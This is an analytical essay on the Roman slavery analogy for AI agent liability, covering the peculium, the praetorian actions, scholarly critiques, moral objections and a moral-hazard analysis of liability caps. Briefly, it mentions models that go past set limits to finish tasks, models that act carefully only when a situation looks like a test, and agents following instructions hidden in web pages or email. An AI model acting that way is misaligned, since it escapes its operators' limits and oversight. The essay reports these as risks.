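# Critiques of the Roman slavery analogy for AI agent liability

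## What the analogy claims and how well it describes Roman law

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone, such as by buying, contracting or writing code, without that person approving each step. Its operator is the person or firm that deploys it and for whom it acts, and its developer is the company that built it. If an AI agent orders ten thousand units when its operator wanted ten, somebody has to bear the loss. Lawyers disagree about who that should be, and some fear a liability gap, where an AI agent causes loss and no person or company is legally responsible.

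Several lawyers and AI researchers have looked to Roman law for a way to handle AI agent liability. Rich Romans ran shops, ships and other businesses through slaves, who bought, sold and borrowed out of their masters' sight. A master would often let such a slave manage a fund called a peculium, which held money, goods and sometimes land or other slaves, all still owned by the master. Under one rule, the slave's creditors could sue the master only up to the value of the peculium. Supporters of the analogy want to give an AI agent a similar fund, a "digital peculium", that would pay claims against it.

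1. Roman slaves traded at their own discretion, yet no creditor could sue them.
2. AI agents are in the same position.
3. The Romans solved the problem with the peculium, which capped what the master owed.
4. So modern legislators should give AI agents a peculium and cap what the operator owes.

Premises 1 and 3 are about Rome, and much Roman legal writing survives to test them against. The two main sources are the *Institutes* of Gaius, a student textbook from the second century AD, and the *Digest*, a collection of excerpts from earlier jurists that the emperor Justinian published in the sixth. They support premise 1. Premise 3 is only partly true, and what it leaves out changes what follows from it.

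### From vending machines to software agents

*Diritto romano e intelligenza artificiale* (De Cristofaro, 2025) traces the comparison to Fritz Günther's 1892 Göttingen dissertation on the law of vending machines. Günther asked whether a customer who puts a coin in the slot makes a contract with someone present or someone absent. He wrote that the machine has much in common with a Roman slave, who was also a "thing", since both acquire for a master rather than for themselves and both stand in for another's will. Roman jurists would have treated a slave's bargain as one between people in the same place, so the machine's could be treated the same way. But Günther thought it more practical not to push the analogy to extremes, since a machine remains a machine and not a person.

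Antonino Cicu, who graduated at Sassari in 1901 with a thesis on the same subject, thought even this conceded too much. He compared the machine to a messenger, who carries the sender's words and adds no will of his own. He complained that another of Günther's Roman parallels, with officials who threw gifts into a crowd, came from a craze for dragging purely modern dealings back to Roman law.

Neither man used the slave to decide who pays when things go wrong. That use began with software agents. In 2002 the Italian legal scholar Giovanni Sartor considered the peculium as a model for them but dropped it in the same passage. He argued that agents have no fixed address and can vanish, split into modules or multiply into identical copies, and that an ordinary company trading through software would achieve much the same limited liability with less risk. The lawyer Andrew Katz was more hopeful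 in 2008, when he asked which elements of Roman legislation would suit autonomous agents. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the philosopher of law Ugo Pagallo proposed a digital peculium that would protect owners from ruin and assure the other party that there was money behind the robot's contracts. He called the Roman original "a sort of proto-limited liability company". In 2020 Katz and a co-author, MacDonald, added a constantly updated public register, where anyone about to deal with an agent could look up what its fund held and what it already owed. In October 2025 the AI researcher Joel Leibo and colleagues took up the Roman model again.

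### The six Roman remedies

Under the old Roman civil law, a contract bound only the people who made it. A slave's promise created at most a natural obligation, a debt that he could validly pay but that no court would enforce. His master owed nothing, even though whatever the slave acquired became the master's property. Suppliers who understood this were reluctant to deal with other people's slaves.

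By the second century BC at the latest, the praetor, the magistrate in charge of litigation, had begun to let such suppliers sue the master. Medieval jurists called these lawsuits the *actiones adiecticiae qualitatis* (adjectitious actions) because they add the master's liability to the slave's debt. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, count six and sort them by whether the master owed the whole debt or only part of it.

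The master owed the whole debt in three situations, all of which required him to have done something to bring the dealings about. If he had put the slave in command of a ship, someone who sold rigging or cargo to the slave could bring the *actio exercitoria*. If he had appointed the slave to manage a shop or other business, a supplier could bring the *actio institoria*. Both actions covered only dealings within the scope of the appointment, so a slave appointed to sell oil did not bind his master by buying racehorses. The third action, *quod iussu*, applied when the master had authorised the transaction itself or ratified it afterwards.

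The other three actions limited what the master owed. The *actio de peculio* applied if the slave had a peculium, even if the master had not authorised the particular deal, and it capped his liability at the net value of that fund. The *actio de in rem verso* made the master liable for any benefit his own estate had gained from the slave's contract, even if he had known nothing about it. The *actio tributoria* applied when the master knew that his slave was trading with goods from the peculium. If the business could not pay everyone, he had to share the trading stock with the outside creditors instead of taking what he was owed first.

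### One debt under four actions

Suppose a slave's peculium consists of trading stock worth 10,000. He owes a supplier 12,000 for goods, and in the household accounts he owes his master 3,000. The amount the supplier recovers depends on which legal action he can bring.

| Action | What must be true | Supplier recovers | Roman source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De peculio* | The slave has a peculium | 7,000 | Gaius 4.73; Digest 15.1.9 |
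| *De peculio* with *de in rem verso* | 2,000 of the goods also went into the master's house | 9,000 | Digest 15.3.5 |
| *Tributoria* | The master knew of the trading | 8,000 | Gaius 4.72; Digest 14.4.1 and 14.4.5 |
| *Institoria* | The master had appointed the slave as manager of this business | 12,000 | Gaius 4.71; Digest 14.3.5 |

The figure of 7,000 is the 10,000 in the peculium less the 3,000 the slave owed his master. The master deducted this debt before the peculium was valued for an outside creditor. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, justified the deduction with the fiction that the master had sued his own slave before the creditor did.

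If the master's household consumed 2,000 worth of the supplier's goods, separate from the 10,000 of stock left in the shop, the supplier adds that 2,000 to the 7,000 and gets 9,000. The master owes the 2,000 on this ground only while the benefit lasts, so he no longer owes it if he has since paid the slave for the goods.

In the *actio tributoria* the master loses his priority. The debts total 15,000 and the stock is worth 10,000, so each creditor receives two thirds of his claim: 8,000 for the supplier and 2,000 for the master. The master made this division himself, and creditors could sue him if he had given them too little. This action was not always the better choice for a creditor. Gaius observes that it reached only the goods the slave traded with, while the *actio de peculio* reached the entire fund, so a creditor of a slave with a small shop and a large farm did better with the *actio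 de peculio*.

The *actio institoria* involves no arithmetic. The master owes 12,000, and the size of the peculium is irrelevant.

So the same debt is worth between 7,000 and 12,000, depending on whether the master appointed the slave, knew of the business or profited from the deal. The cap protected masters who had stayed out of the business. This raises a problem for premise 3, because an operator who sets up an AI agent to buy supplies looks much more like the master who appointed a manager.

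### What simplified accounts leave out

Pagallo discusses the *actio institoria* and cites the right passages of the Digest, but De Cristofaro fairly complains that Pagallo never works out how it differs from the *actio de peculio*. The passages show why the difference matters. A master who wanted to limit a manager's authority could put up a notice, which Ulpian says had to be in clear letters, in front of the shop, in Greek or Latin according to the place, and on display all the time. If rain or age had made it unreadable, the master was liable as if it had never been there. Paul takes the extreme case of a sign that forbids all business with the slave Januarius, and says it frees the master from the *actio institoria* but not from the *actio de peculio*. The peculium was therefore a minimum as well as a maximum, since a master could refuse to stand behind his slave's dealings and still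 owe up to the value of the fund.

The peculium belonged to the master throughout, though popular versions of the analogy also tend to picture it as the slave's own money or as something close to a company. Paul does call it a sort of estate, "as if" of a free man, but this is only a comparison. Creditors could not count on it as a reserve either. Jurists valued it as it stood at the time of judgment, when it might be larger than on the day of the contract or might be empty, and Paul reports that a creditor could not demand security against its future growth. Even Heine and Quintavalla get this wrong when they describe the limit as the peculium "originally granted to the slave". A registered fund with a guaranteed balance, of the kind Katz and MacDonald propose, may well be an improvement on the Roman one, but it is a modern invention and has to be justified on modern grounds.

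The peculium could limit a master's liability for a slave's contracts, but not for wrongs such as theft or injury. The victim of a wrong sued the master, who could either pay the damages or hand over the slave (noxal surrender). Gaius explains in *Institutes* 4.75 that it would be unjust for the wickedness of sons or slaves to cause their fathers or masters any loss beyond the offenders' own bodies. The master's liability was therefore capped at the slave's value. The cap did not apply if the master had known of the wrong and let it happen, because the victim could then sue him for his own part in it. Pagallo extends his digital peculium to wrongs as well as contracts, but the Roman peculium offers no precedent for covering wrongs.

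The Italian historian Eva Cantarella raised noxal surrender as an alternative precedent in a 2017 newspaper column but immediately mocked the idea, asking what people with enormous claims would say on receiving some old used robots of little value. De Cristofaro thinks she identified the central problem. A surrendered slave had a market price and could work for the victim, whereas a dangerous program may sit in a cheap casing, or the operator may only rent it by subscription and have nothing to hand over. With a fleet of driverless cars, it is unclear whether the relevant value is that of one car or of the whole system. Doctrine is also an obstacle, because the master's liability derived from the slave's, and a machine, unlike a slave, cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense.

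Günther's remark that the slave was "also a thing" needs similar qualification. Gaius lists slaves among the things one can own, but he also begins his law of persons by dividing all human beings into free people and slaves. Roman jurists kept both classifications, and the remedies make little sense unless slaves are also classed as persons, because they presuppose someone who can make a bargain.

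Most of these rules also applied to people who were not slaves. Gaius discusses sons and slaves together, because a Roman son of any age remained in his father's power until the father died or released him. A forty-year-old son could hold a peculium and own none of it, although his creditors could also sue him personally, which a slave's creditors could not do. Ulpian says in Digest 14.3.7 that it hardly matters whether a business manager is a man or a woman, free or a slave. The *actio institoria* was a rule about appointing people to run a business, so a lawyer can borrow it without comparing AI agents to slaves.

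### What critics and defenders make of the record

De Cristofaro concludes that comparing slaves to machines is fundamentally misleading, chiefly because the slave was a human being whom the law had deprived of standing. He does not reject the remedies along with the comparison. In his reading, the peculium arose to set the limits of the master's liability, not to exclude it.

The supplier is 5,000 short either way, but the distinction matters because of what the law was beforehand. Before the praetor stepped in, the supplier could recover nothing from the master, so the *actio de peculio* raised the master's liability from zero to 7,000. A digital peculium would also use a fund as the limit, but it would usually reduce what creditors could recover. Where an operator is already fully liable for the contracts its software makes, a cap would lower that liability from 12,000 to 7,000. There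 may still be good reasons to want such a cap, but Roman practice is not one of them.

De Cristofaro tries to respect this in his own proposal. He would keep a fund for each artificial agent, back it with compulsory insurance, and add a modern version of the *actio de in rem verso*, so that a creditor could claim beyond the fund whenever the operator had profited from the deal. He rejects a fund that shields the people who benefit.

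Heine and Quintavalla defend the use of Roman law on different grounds. They grant that slaves could think and feel and that AI systems cannot, and they say that Roman law offers no blueprint. They find the whole set of six actions instructive because the praetors matched the master's liability to the slave's role instead of looking for a single best rule. Modern legislators could do the same. An operator might have unlimited liability for the tasks it gave an AI agent, as under the *actio institoria*. Where a person and a machine work so closely together that nobody can tell whose decision caused the breach, legislators could follow the *actio de in rem verso* and hold whoever benefited liable. The *actio tributoria* could be a model for a rule on owners who let their systems make too many risky deals while securing their own gains first.

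This argument is much better than the one from the peculium alone, and the errors listed above do not affect it. However, it relies less on history, so it proves less. It is sensible for liability to vary with the agent's role, but one could reach that conclusion without Roman law.

Their second lesson, about gradual growth, is less certain. The praetors introduced the actions one after another, and scholars dispute the order. Most think that full liability came first and that the limited actions followed, once unlimited risk had begun to discourage business. The historian Luuk de Ligt argues instead that the praetor began with the *actio de peculio*, under which a master at least knew how much he could lose, and added full liability as people came to trust slaves in business. Heine and Quintavalla admit that the evidence cannot settle the matter. They still suggest that starting AI systems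 with limited liability and adding more elaborate rules later is less far-fetched than it sounds. Only de Ligt's order supports that suggestion. The majority view supports starting with full liability and adding a cap later if trade needs one. Under either order, later remedies supplemented the earlier ones and did not replace them.

Critics of the analogy also simplify Roman law. De Cristofaro criticizes Pagallo for writing that Nero left Helius, a former slave, with power to convict or seize anyone in Rome, and says he can find no ancient text to support this. But Cassius Dio reports in book 63 of his history that Helius had authority to confiscate property and to banish or execute citizens of every rank. De Cristofaro is right that Helius was by then a freedman and so a poor example of what slaves could do.

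Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who criticises the analogy, wrote in 2026 that only free male citizens were legal subjects in Rome. That is wrong about both men and women. A forty-year-old son with a living father was a free male citizen, but in general he owned nothing. A woman whose father had died, and who had not passed into a husband's power, owned property, inherited and made contracts. She needed a guardian's approval for certain transactions, but Gaius remarks that adult women managed their own affairs and that the approval was often a formality. She could also take the master's place as defendant in these lawsuits. Creditors could sue the person who operated a ship for the shipmaster's debts, and Ulpian says in Digest 14.1.1 that it makes little difference whether that person is a man or a woman.

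## Human slaves and AI agents: judgment, motive and the moral objection

Premise 2 is that AI agents are in the same position as Roman slaves who traded. This is plainly true in one respect, because a creditor can sue neither. But the Roman remedies also depended on what the slave could do and what he wanted. A trading slave used judgment and had motives that his master and the law could use to influence him. He remained one identifiable person from year to year, and he could answer for what he had done, sometimes in court. An AI agent may share only some of these traits.

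### Judgment

Roman slaves ran banks, commanded ships and practised medicine. Heine and Quintavalla wrote in 2023 that a slave's range of activity was far broader than an AI system's. That was fair at the time but is now out of date. The agents of late 2026 buy goods, answer correspondence, do research and finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at some things that any shop assistant finds easy, and most cannot do physical work such as unloading a ship. But an operator can give an agent as much discretion in buying and selling as a Roman shop manager had.

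Agents also resemble slaves in that outsiders can manipulate them. The praetor let a master recover double damages from anyone who maliciously persuaded his slave to do something that made the slave worse. Ulpian's examples in Digest 11.3 include persuading a slave steward to falsify the accounts. Today someone can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them, which could not happen with Günther's vending machine.

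The main difference is that AI agents can be copied. A slave who misread a price list lost money for one master, but if a popular model misreads a certain kind of price list, thousands of operators may make the same bad purchase in the same week. An operator does not spread his risk by running ten copies. A Roman supplier could learn that one slave was careful and another was not, whereas a supplier who has a bad experience with one AI agent learns something about every agent built on the same model, though their instructions and tools may differ.

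### Motive

A slave with a peculium had good reasons to look after it. His master could take it back or let him buy his freedom with it. Paul says in Digest 15.1.53 that a slave whose master freed him without withdrawing the peculium kept it. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, cites an estimate that masters in the early empire freed one slave in ten every five years. Economists explain this as an exchange in which masters offered the prospect of freedom and got better work than cruelty could produce. But masters could always use cruelty, and Deibel records the beatings, sexual exploitation and torture that most slaves suffered.

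An AI agent has motives only in a thin sense. Developers reward a model in training for some behaviour, and the finished model tends to repeat whatever earned the reward, but it is often unclear what that was. A model that handled every test purchase carefully may have learned to buy carefully, or to do so only when the situation looks like a test. Slaves also deceived their masters, but a master at least knew what it is like to want freedom. An AI agent has no reason to care about an empty fund unless someone has trained or instructed it to consider the balance.

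### Auer's argument against liable software

The German legal theorist Marietta Auer turned this difference into an argument against giving software agents any legal status. She was arguing against Gunther Teubner, another German legal theorist, whose *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2019) proposed a limited status, just enough for an agent to represent its operator in making contracts and to count as the operator's assistant in performing them. An agent would qualify if its program had to choose between alternatives by weighing several criteria, and if the programmer could correct its choices but not predict them or explain them afterwards. Teubner calls this decision under uncertainty. He considers feelings, consciousness and even intelligence irrelevant.

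Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, replied on the same day. She asked what the rules on agents are for. A human agent may exceed his authority, and German law discourages this by making him personally liable. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Liability rules steer beings who respond to sanctions.
2. Programmers can build software in advance so that it does not exceed its authority.
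3. So there is no point in making software liable for exceeding it.

Auer asks why anyone would program a machine to worry about fictional liability on its fictional capital when they could program it to stay within its authority from the start. She adds that this should be easy if the machines are as intelligent as Teubner supposes. She sees liability as a makeshift solution for imperfect beings like humans, one that digital intelligences fortunately do not need.

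The second premise is partly right. An operator who wants ten units can stop an agent from buying ten thousand by setting a spending limit in ordinary software outside the model. The payment will then fail whatever the model outputs. Limits on which suppliers an agent can pay and which systems it can reach work the same way, if someone sets them up correctly.

But much of an agent's authority is vaguer than that. An instruction such as "Buy what the kitchen needs at a sensible price" leaves the limit to the agent's judgment, and no payment system can check it. The operator then depends on the model, which developers train on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Current models usually keep within their instructions, but developers have found models going past limits to finish a task. Auer expected greater intelligence to make the programming easy, but it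 has not, partly because a more capable agent also finds more ways around an obstacle.

So her second premise fails for the open-ended tasks that make agents useful. This does not justify making agents themselves liable, because her first premise still holds. An agent that does not mind losing a lawsuit will not behave better because it is sued, even if nobody can fully program it in advance.

One reply is that only the operator needs the incentive. Roman suppliers sued the master, and a master who stood to lose 12,000 had reason to choose his manager carefully, whatever the manager hoped or feared. Under Teubner's scheme, the operator likewise pays for the agent's wrongful decisions. Auer would make liability depend on the care that people owe in programming and using software, and she expects courts to apply increasingly objective standards. Her argument therefore counts against an agent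 that owes debts of its own, and hardly at all against a liable operator. The operator cannot retrain the model, however, so the developer also needs some incentive. The developer's closest Roman counterpart is the slave dealer, who had to disclose whether a slave was ill or inclined to run away.

Another reply is that slaves and AI agents raise the same problem of delegation under uncertainty. A master in Rome with a shop in Ostia profited from decisions he could not check beforehand, as an operator does now. Auer answers that unpredictability is just a technical risk, like those in construction or road traffic. In her view, it does not make software legally autonomous, which would require the ability to shape its own affairs by binding declarations. She is right that unpredictability gives no reason for a new legal status. But the Roman slave had no such autonomy either, and his master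 still needed rules. The comparison works best between the two principals, master and operator, and requires very little resemblance between the slave and the machine.

### Sanctions, copies and identity

Auer's first premise has its own critics. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that a sanction can act as feedback from which an agent learns not to repeat an error. They compare assigning legal responsibility to credit assignment in machine learning, which means finding the part of a system that caused a mistake and adjusting it. Their examples of sanctions include cutting an agent off from communication networks and giving it a bank account that deactivates when empty.

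Software can respond to a penalty without feeling anything, but a court judgment does not by itself retrain a model. If a creditor takes 7,000 out of an agent's fund, the model stays the same until a developer retrains it or the operator rewrites its instructions. A slave who lost his peculium knew about the loss himself. Correcting an AI agent usually depends on other people, who will act only if the loss matters to them.

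Leibo and colleagues argue that AI agents also lack what they call "identity friction". People cannot easily change their bodies or social ties to escape a penalty, but a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. The owners of an indebted firm may do something similar when they close it and open a "phoenix company".

In Roman law, liability for a wrong followed the wrongdoer, as Gaius explains in *Institutes* 4.77. If the slave had a new master, the victim sued the new master, and if the slave had been freed, the victim sued him directly. Ulpian says in Digest 44.7.14 that freed slaves remained bound by their wrongs, but that the contracts they had made as slaves created only natural obligations. A freedman could therefore be sued for a theft he had committed as a slave, but not for a trading debt from that time. Deibel describes slaves as responsible for their wrongs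 while still in slavery, though not yet accountable in court. An AI agent does not become accountable later.

It is also harder to identify the wrongdoer. The same agent may run in many places at once, and its developer may replace the underlying model overnight. The base model may come from one company, further training from another and data from a third. Leibo and colleagues would address this through registration. Agents could have persistent identities, deposits that they forfeit for violations, and records linking each copy to its parent. A sanctioned operator might be allowed new agents only on probation. This could work well for agents that need access to regulated markets, but it depends on model providers and trading partners refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Where many algorithms interact, Teubner finds no definite actor to give a status to, so he proposes risk pools whose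 members the law would make liable together.

Leibo and colleagues worry most about an agent that pays its own server bills and keeps running after its owner dies. For this case they turn to maritime law rather than the peculium. A court can arrest and sell a ship when its owners are out of reach, and they take this as a precedent for treating the agent itself as a legal person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, instead read such lawsuits as decisions about the property of absent people, not as holding the ship responsible. On either reading, the peculium does not help with an ownerless agent, because there must be a master to sue.

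### The moral objections

A simpler objection, which many readers will already have, is that slavery was an atrocity and supporters of the analogy treat it as a source of drafting ideas. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, remarks drily that relying on long-discarded slave law "is not the strongest case to be made".

Deibel anticipates the moral objection in a footnote and returns to it in her conclusion. She writes that slavery was and is immoral and that her article does not defend it. She is interested in slavery as a legal construction, not as a social institution. The disclaimer is sincere, but it does not answer the objection, because the construction and the institution worked together. The peculium motivated slaves partly because their masters could take it away, refuse them freedom and have them flogged. A lawyer who admires how well the peculium encouraged trade is admiring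 a scheme that relied partly on coercion. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because a digital fund without the coercion may not have the same effects.

The comparison may also demean enslaved people. Chesterman warns that equating AI with oppressed humans risks trivialising the achievement of human rights. The comparison also repeats slave owners' descriptions of slaves as tools. Aristotle called the slave a living tool, and imagined that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Varro, writing on farming in the first century BC, listed slaves as the speaking part of the equipment, alongside the oxen and the carts. Deibel avoids this by insisting that slaves were "autonomous, sentient and intelligent", which is true but makes them a worse match for software.

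The title of Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) is the best-known slogan in this debate, but Bryson, a computer scientist, wanted nothing like a digital peculium. By slaves she means "servants you own", not "people you own". She fears that treating machines as persons devalues real people and lets those in charge escape blame. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib and ignoring the chain of command. She wants operators and manufacturers to answer for robots as they do for any other tool, so the robot would not be a separate defendant. Bryson later accepted that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history. The word also added little to her argument, which was about owning machines that are not persons.

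A different objection to the model is that if AI systems had moral status, meaning that they mattered for their own sake and people could wrong them, owning them and making them work would be wrong no matter who paid their creditors. Chesterman thinks there is not yet evidence that would justify recognising any AI system as a person on such grounds. Alexander and colleagues agree that the law should go on treating today's systems as objects, but they think some future systems, if human-like enough, may need recognition as persons with rights that no state could simply withdraw, including freedom from slavery.

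They argue from legal coherence, without assuming that the systems will suffer. They say the double status of slaves produced extreme contradictions and ultimately war, presumably the American Civil War, and they expect a hybrid status for AI to fail too. But Rome kept its own hybrid for many centuries, so the prediction of collapse is weaker than they suggest, although a stable arrangement can still be wicked.

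Leibo and colleagues are willing to split the bundle of rights and duties. They want "contracting without consciousness attribution", and they point out that courts once treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons in order to hold them responsible for their acts. To a critic, this precedent illustrates the injustice, because slaves counted as persons when there was something to blame them for. The same treatment would not be unjust to an entity with no interests of its own, so the objection depends largely on whether AI agents have interests. Leibo and colleagues decline to treat personhood as a fact to be discovered.

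Bryson proposes to prevent the problem, arguing that builders have a duty to make robots to which nobody owes anything. A robot should have a mass-produced body, a continuously backed-up mind and no capacity to suffer, so that no one would hesitate to save a human rather than a robot from a fire. Her proposal depends on the same assumption as Auer's second premise, that makers decide what their machines want. If training can produce motives that developers did not choose and cannot fully read, developers cannot be certain that it produces no welfare either. Nobody can therefore be sure of having met Bryson's duty, although this is not evidence that current agents suffer. Her backups would also make robots hard to punish, like Leibo's agent, because anyone could restore their minds from a copy.

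The last objection is that slavery damages slave owners and their institutions as well as slaves. The philosopher David Gunkel, a persistent critic of the idea that robots should be slaves, makes this argument. He draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who compared the two banks of the Ohio River in the 1830s and thought that slavery had taught white Kentuckians to despise work. People who get used to ordering a human-like servant about might likewise carry the habit over to humans. The evidence is mixed. Leibo and colleagues recount that American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their Packbot robots names and promotions, and risked their own lives to protect them, though they knew the robots could not suffer. The objection mainly applies to how companies design household machines and how people talk to them, since buying liability insurance for a purchasing agent is unlikely to make people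 cruel.

### Borrowing the rules without the slaves

Supporters can reply that the rules are separable from slavery because they also covered sons and free managers. The strength of this reply depends on the rule. It fully answers the first two objections for the *actio institoria*, which never required the manager to be a slave.

The reply is weaker for the peculium. Only someone in another person's power had one, so the alternative to slavery as a model is a father's lifelong power over his adult children, which is less shocking but hardly attractive. The reply fails for noxal surrender, because Justinian abolished the surrender of children as too harsh (*Institutes* 4.8.7) but kept the surrender of slaves.

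The objection from moral status applies whichever Roman rule the law borrows, because an agent that mattered for its own sake would be no better off under a rule about sons than under one about slaves. But the objection is to owning such agents at all, and it would apply equally in a legal system without the peculium. Gunkel's worry about masters applies only where people keep the vocabulary of slavery or build machines that encourage people to act as masters.

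This reply also has the drawback of leaving out the slave, who is the closest legal match to an AI agent among the people who did business for a Roman household. Creditors could sue a free manager or a son personally, but they cannot sue an AI agent.

Answering one of these criticisms strengthens the other. Auer objects that software is too unlike a person for liability to influence its behavior, while the moral critics object to putting anything like a person in a slave's position. If developers answered Auer by building an agent that wanted to keep its fund, hoped for release, could not copy itself and could truthfully account for its decisions, a peculium would work on it much as it worked on a Roman slave. But people would also have the strongest reasons not to own that agent. A peculium would give an agent without hopes or fears no reason to behave well, though owning such an agent would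 not raise the same moral worry.

Supporters of the analogy can reply that judgment doesn't require welfare. An agent might choose well between suppliers even if nothing matters to it, and current agents may be like this. Such an agent would still create the problem the praetors faced, because its decisions would bind someone who had not made them. But only the Roman rules that influenced the master's behavior would carry over. A slave also took care for the sake of his savings and his freedom, and without that motive in the agent, the operator's liability would have to provide all the incentive for care.

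## Whether a capped fund encourages carelessness

If the operator's liability has to provide all the incentive for care, it matters how much the operator can lose. Supporters of the digital peculium give two different answers, often without noticing the difference.

A fund can either cap what the operator owes or serve as security, meaning money the operator must keep available for victims. If an agent backed by a $1 million fund causes a $10 million loss, under a cap the victims share the $1 million and the operator owes nothing more. If the fund is security, the victims can count on at least $1 million, and the operator still owes them the other $9 million.

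Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, leans towards security. He imagines a fleet of shared self-driving cars with a built-in digital peculium, a counterpart to the public funds that pay victims of road accidents. But in his 2013 book he also wanted to protect owners from ruin, which requires a cap. Leibo and colleagues describe the Roman fund as a cap on the owner's liability, then in the same paragraph propose security in the form of something like an escrow account, with registered capital or insurance to cover damage. The legal scholar Takashi Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, hopes to reuse the Roman rules that supported "their masters and creditors", although it is a cap that helps the masters and security that helps the creditors.

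The standard economic objection to such funds is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. This is a serious objection to capping an operator's liability at the fund's value, but it hardly applies to a fund that only serves as security, because the operator still owes the whole loss.

### A $1 million cap on a $10 million risk

Suppose an agent would earn its operator $60,000 a year, with a 1% chance each year of causing other people a $10 million loss. For $30,000 a year, the operator could have an engineer approve the agent's riskier actions, which would halve that chance. Assume the operator can afford the $10 million, cares only about average profit, and is strictly liable, meaning victims need not prove it was at fault.

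Society is better off without this agent. It causes an average of $100,000 in harm a year, which is $40,000 more than its benefit. The precaution cuts the harm to $50,000 but costs $30,000, so society still loses $20,000.

| Operator's liability | Average profit without precaution | Average profit with precaution | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ($10 million) | −$40,000 | −$20,000 | Does not deploy |
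| Capped at $3 million | $30,000 | $15,000 | Deploys without precaution |
| Capped at $1 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | Deploys without precaution |

Under the $1 million cap, the operator's expected liability is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. The precaution would cost $30,000 and reduce that liability by only half, or $5,000. So the operator deploys an agent it should not have deployed, and runs it without the precaution.

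Any cap below $6 million has the same result, because deploying is profitable when 1% of the cap is less than $60,000, and the precaution is unprofitable when 0.5% of the cap is less than $30,000. A cap of $7 million would do no harm here because the operator would not deploy, so a cap does not always have to equal the possible loss. But the safe level depends on the agent, so a legislature that sets one cap for all agents will get many of them wrong. If this agent earned $75,000, society would still be better off without it, but the cap would have to be at least $9 million to keep the operator from deploying it.

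### Defendants too poor to pay

Economists studied the same problem long before anyone proposed to cap liability for AI agents, because many defendants cannot pay what they owe. The standard analysis is Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant it should not and then spend too little on safety.

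In Shavell's model, a potential injurer spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p*(*x*) of a harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but an injurer who owns only *y*, less than *h*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Each dollar he spends on care prevents as much harm as it would if he could pay for all of *h*, but it saves him less, so he takes less care. If he owns little enough, he takes none. A liability cap has the same effect as a low *y*, so a company with $50 million and a $1 million cap has the same incentives as a company that owns only $1 million.

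The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where the operator pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the law counts the engineer's approval as proper care. The operator in the example can then avoid all liability for $30,000, and it will do so under any cap above $3 million, compared with $6 million under strict liability. But it will then deploy the agent even without a cap, although the agent does more harm than good, because the operator keeps $30,000 a year and the victims bear the remaining risk.

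### The objection to electronic persons

Critics first made the moral hazard objection against a more ambitious proposal. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In Pagallo's summary, Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned that year that people might use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that robots might violate people's rights with nobody to answer for it. The law could make a robot's creator put money in an account, but victims would have no recourse once the account was empty.

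Their precedent was the International Tin Council, a body that governments had set up to support the price of tin. It borrowed heavily and became insolvent when the price collapsed. In 1989 the House of Lords held that its creditors could not recover from the member states, because the debts belonged to the Council.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, rejected the idea of electronic persons in *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion its members adopted by 159 votes to 3. The EESC reasoned, in a passage quoted in the preface to De Cristofaro's book, that liability corrects people's behaviour and that this effect could disappear if liability moved from the manufacturer to the robot. In a later position paper, the EESC (2019) added that moral hazard would arise in both the development and the use of AI.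 Chesterman worries about engineers and developers who "program autonomy into systems and then disclaim control". He points out that suing a self-driving car is an empty formality if the car owns nothing.

Pagallo replies that Bryson and her co-authors confuse giving an agent a fund with making it a legal person. An agent can have a fund for its business dealings without becoming a legal person, just as a slave could. He is right, and Izumo agrees, but this does not answer the objection. An operator that can lose at most $1 million has the same reason to skip the precaution whether or not its agent is a legal person.

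Pagallo also treats accountability as partly an empirical matter. He recommends testing registries, insurance and funds in special zones like the one Japan opened for robots in Tsukuba in 2011. This is a better reply, because trials could show how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are, which regulators and insurers need to know to set a sensible cap or premium.

### Insurance and minimum capital

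Many on both sides of the argument want compulsory insurance. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, strongly supports it for owners, users and operators of AI. The Council would let injured people claim directly from the insurer without proving fault, and would add a fund for accidents involving uninsured or untraced robots.

Insurance can remove the moral hazard only if it covers losses above the cap. If the operator in the example had to insure against the full $10 million, and the insurer charged the average cost of claims, the premium would be $100,000 a year, or $50,000 with the precaution. Either way, the agent would cost more than it earned, so the operator would not deploy it. If the law keeps the $1 million cap and requires insurance only up to that amount, the premium is $10,000, which the operator expected to pay anyway, so the requirement changes nothing.

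The premium also has to depend on the risk. Suppose a more useful agent earns $120,000 and poses the same danger. If the insurer can check for the $30,000 precaution, the operator will take it, pay $80,000 in all for the precaution and the premium, and keep $40,000. If the insurer cannot check, a fully insured operator has no reason to take the precaution. The insurer expects this and charges $100,000, and the operator deploys the agent without the precaution and keeps $20,000. Shavell proves more generally that compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot.

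AI agents probably fall somewhere between these cases. An insurer can verify a spending limit more easily than whether the engineer who approves the agent's actions reads them first. Insurers also rely on claims being spread out, but copies of a faulty model may all fail at once.

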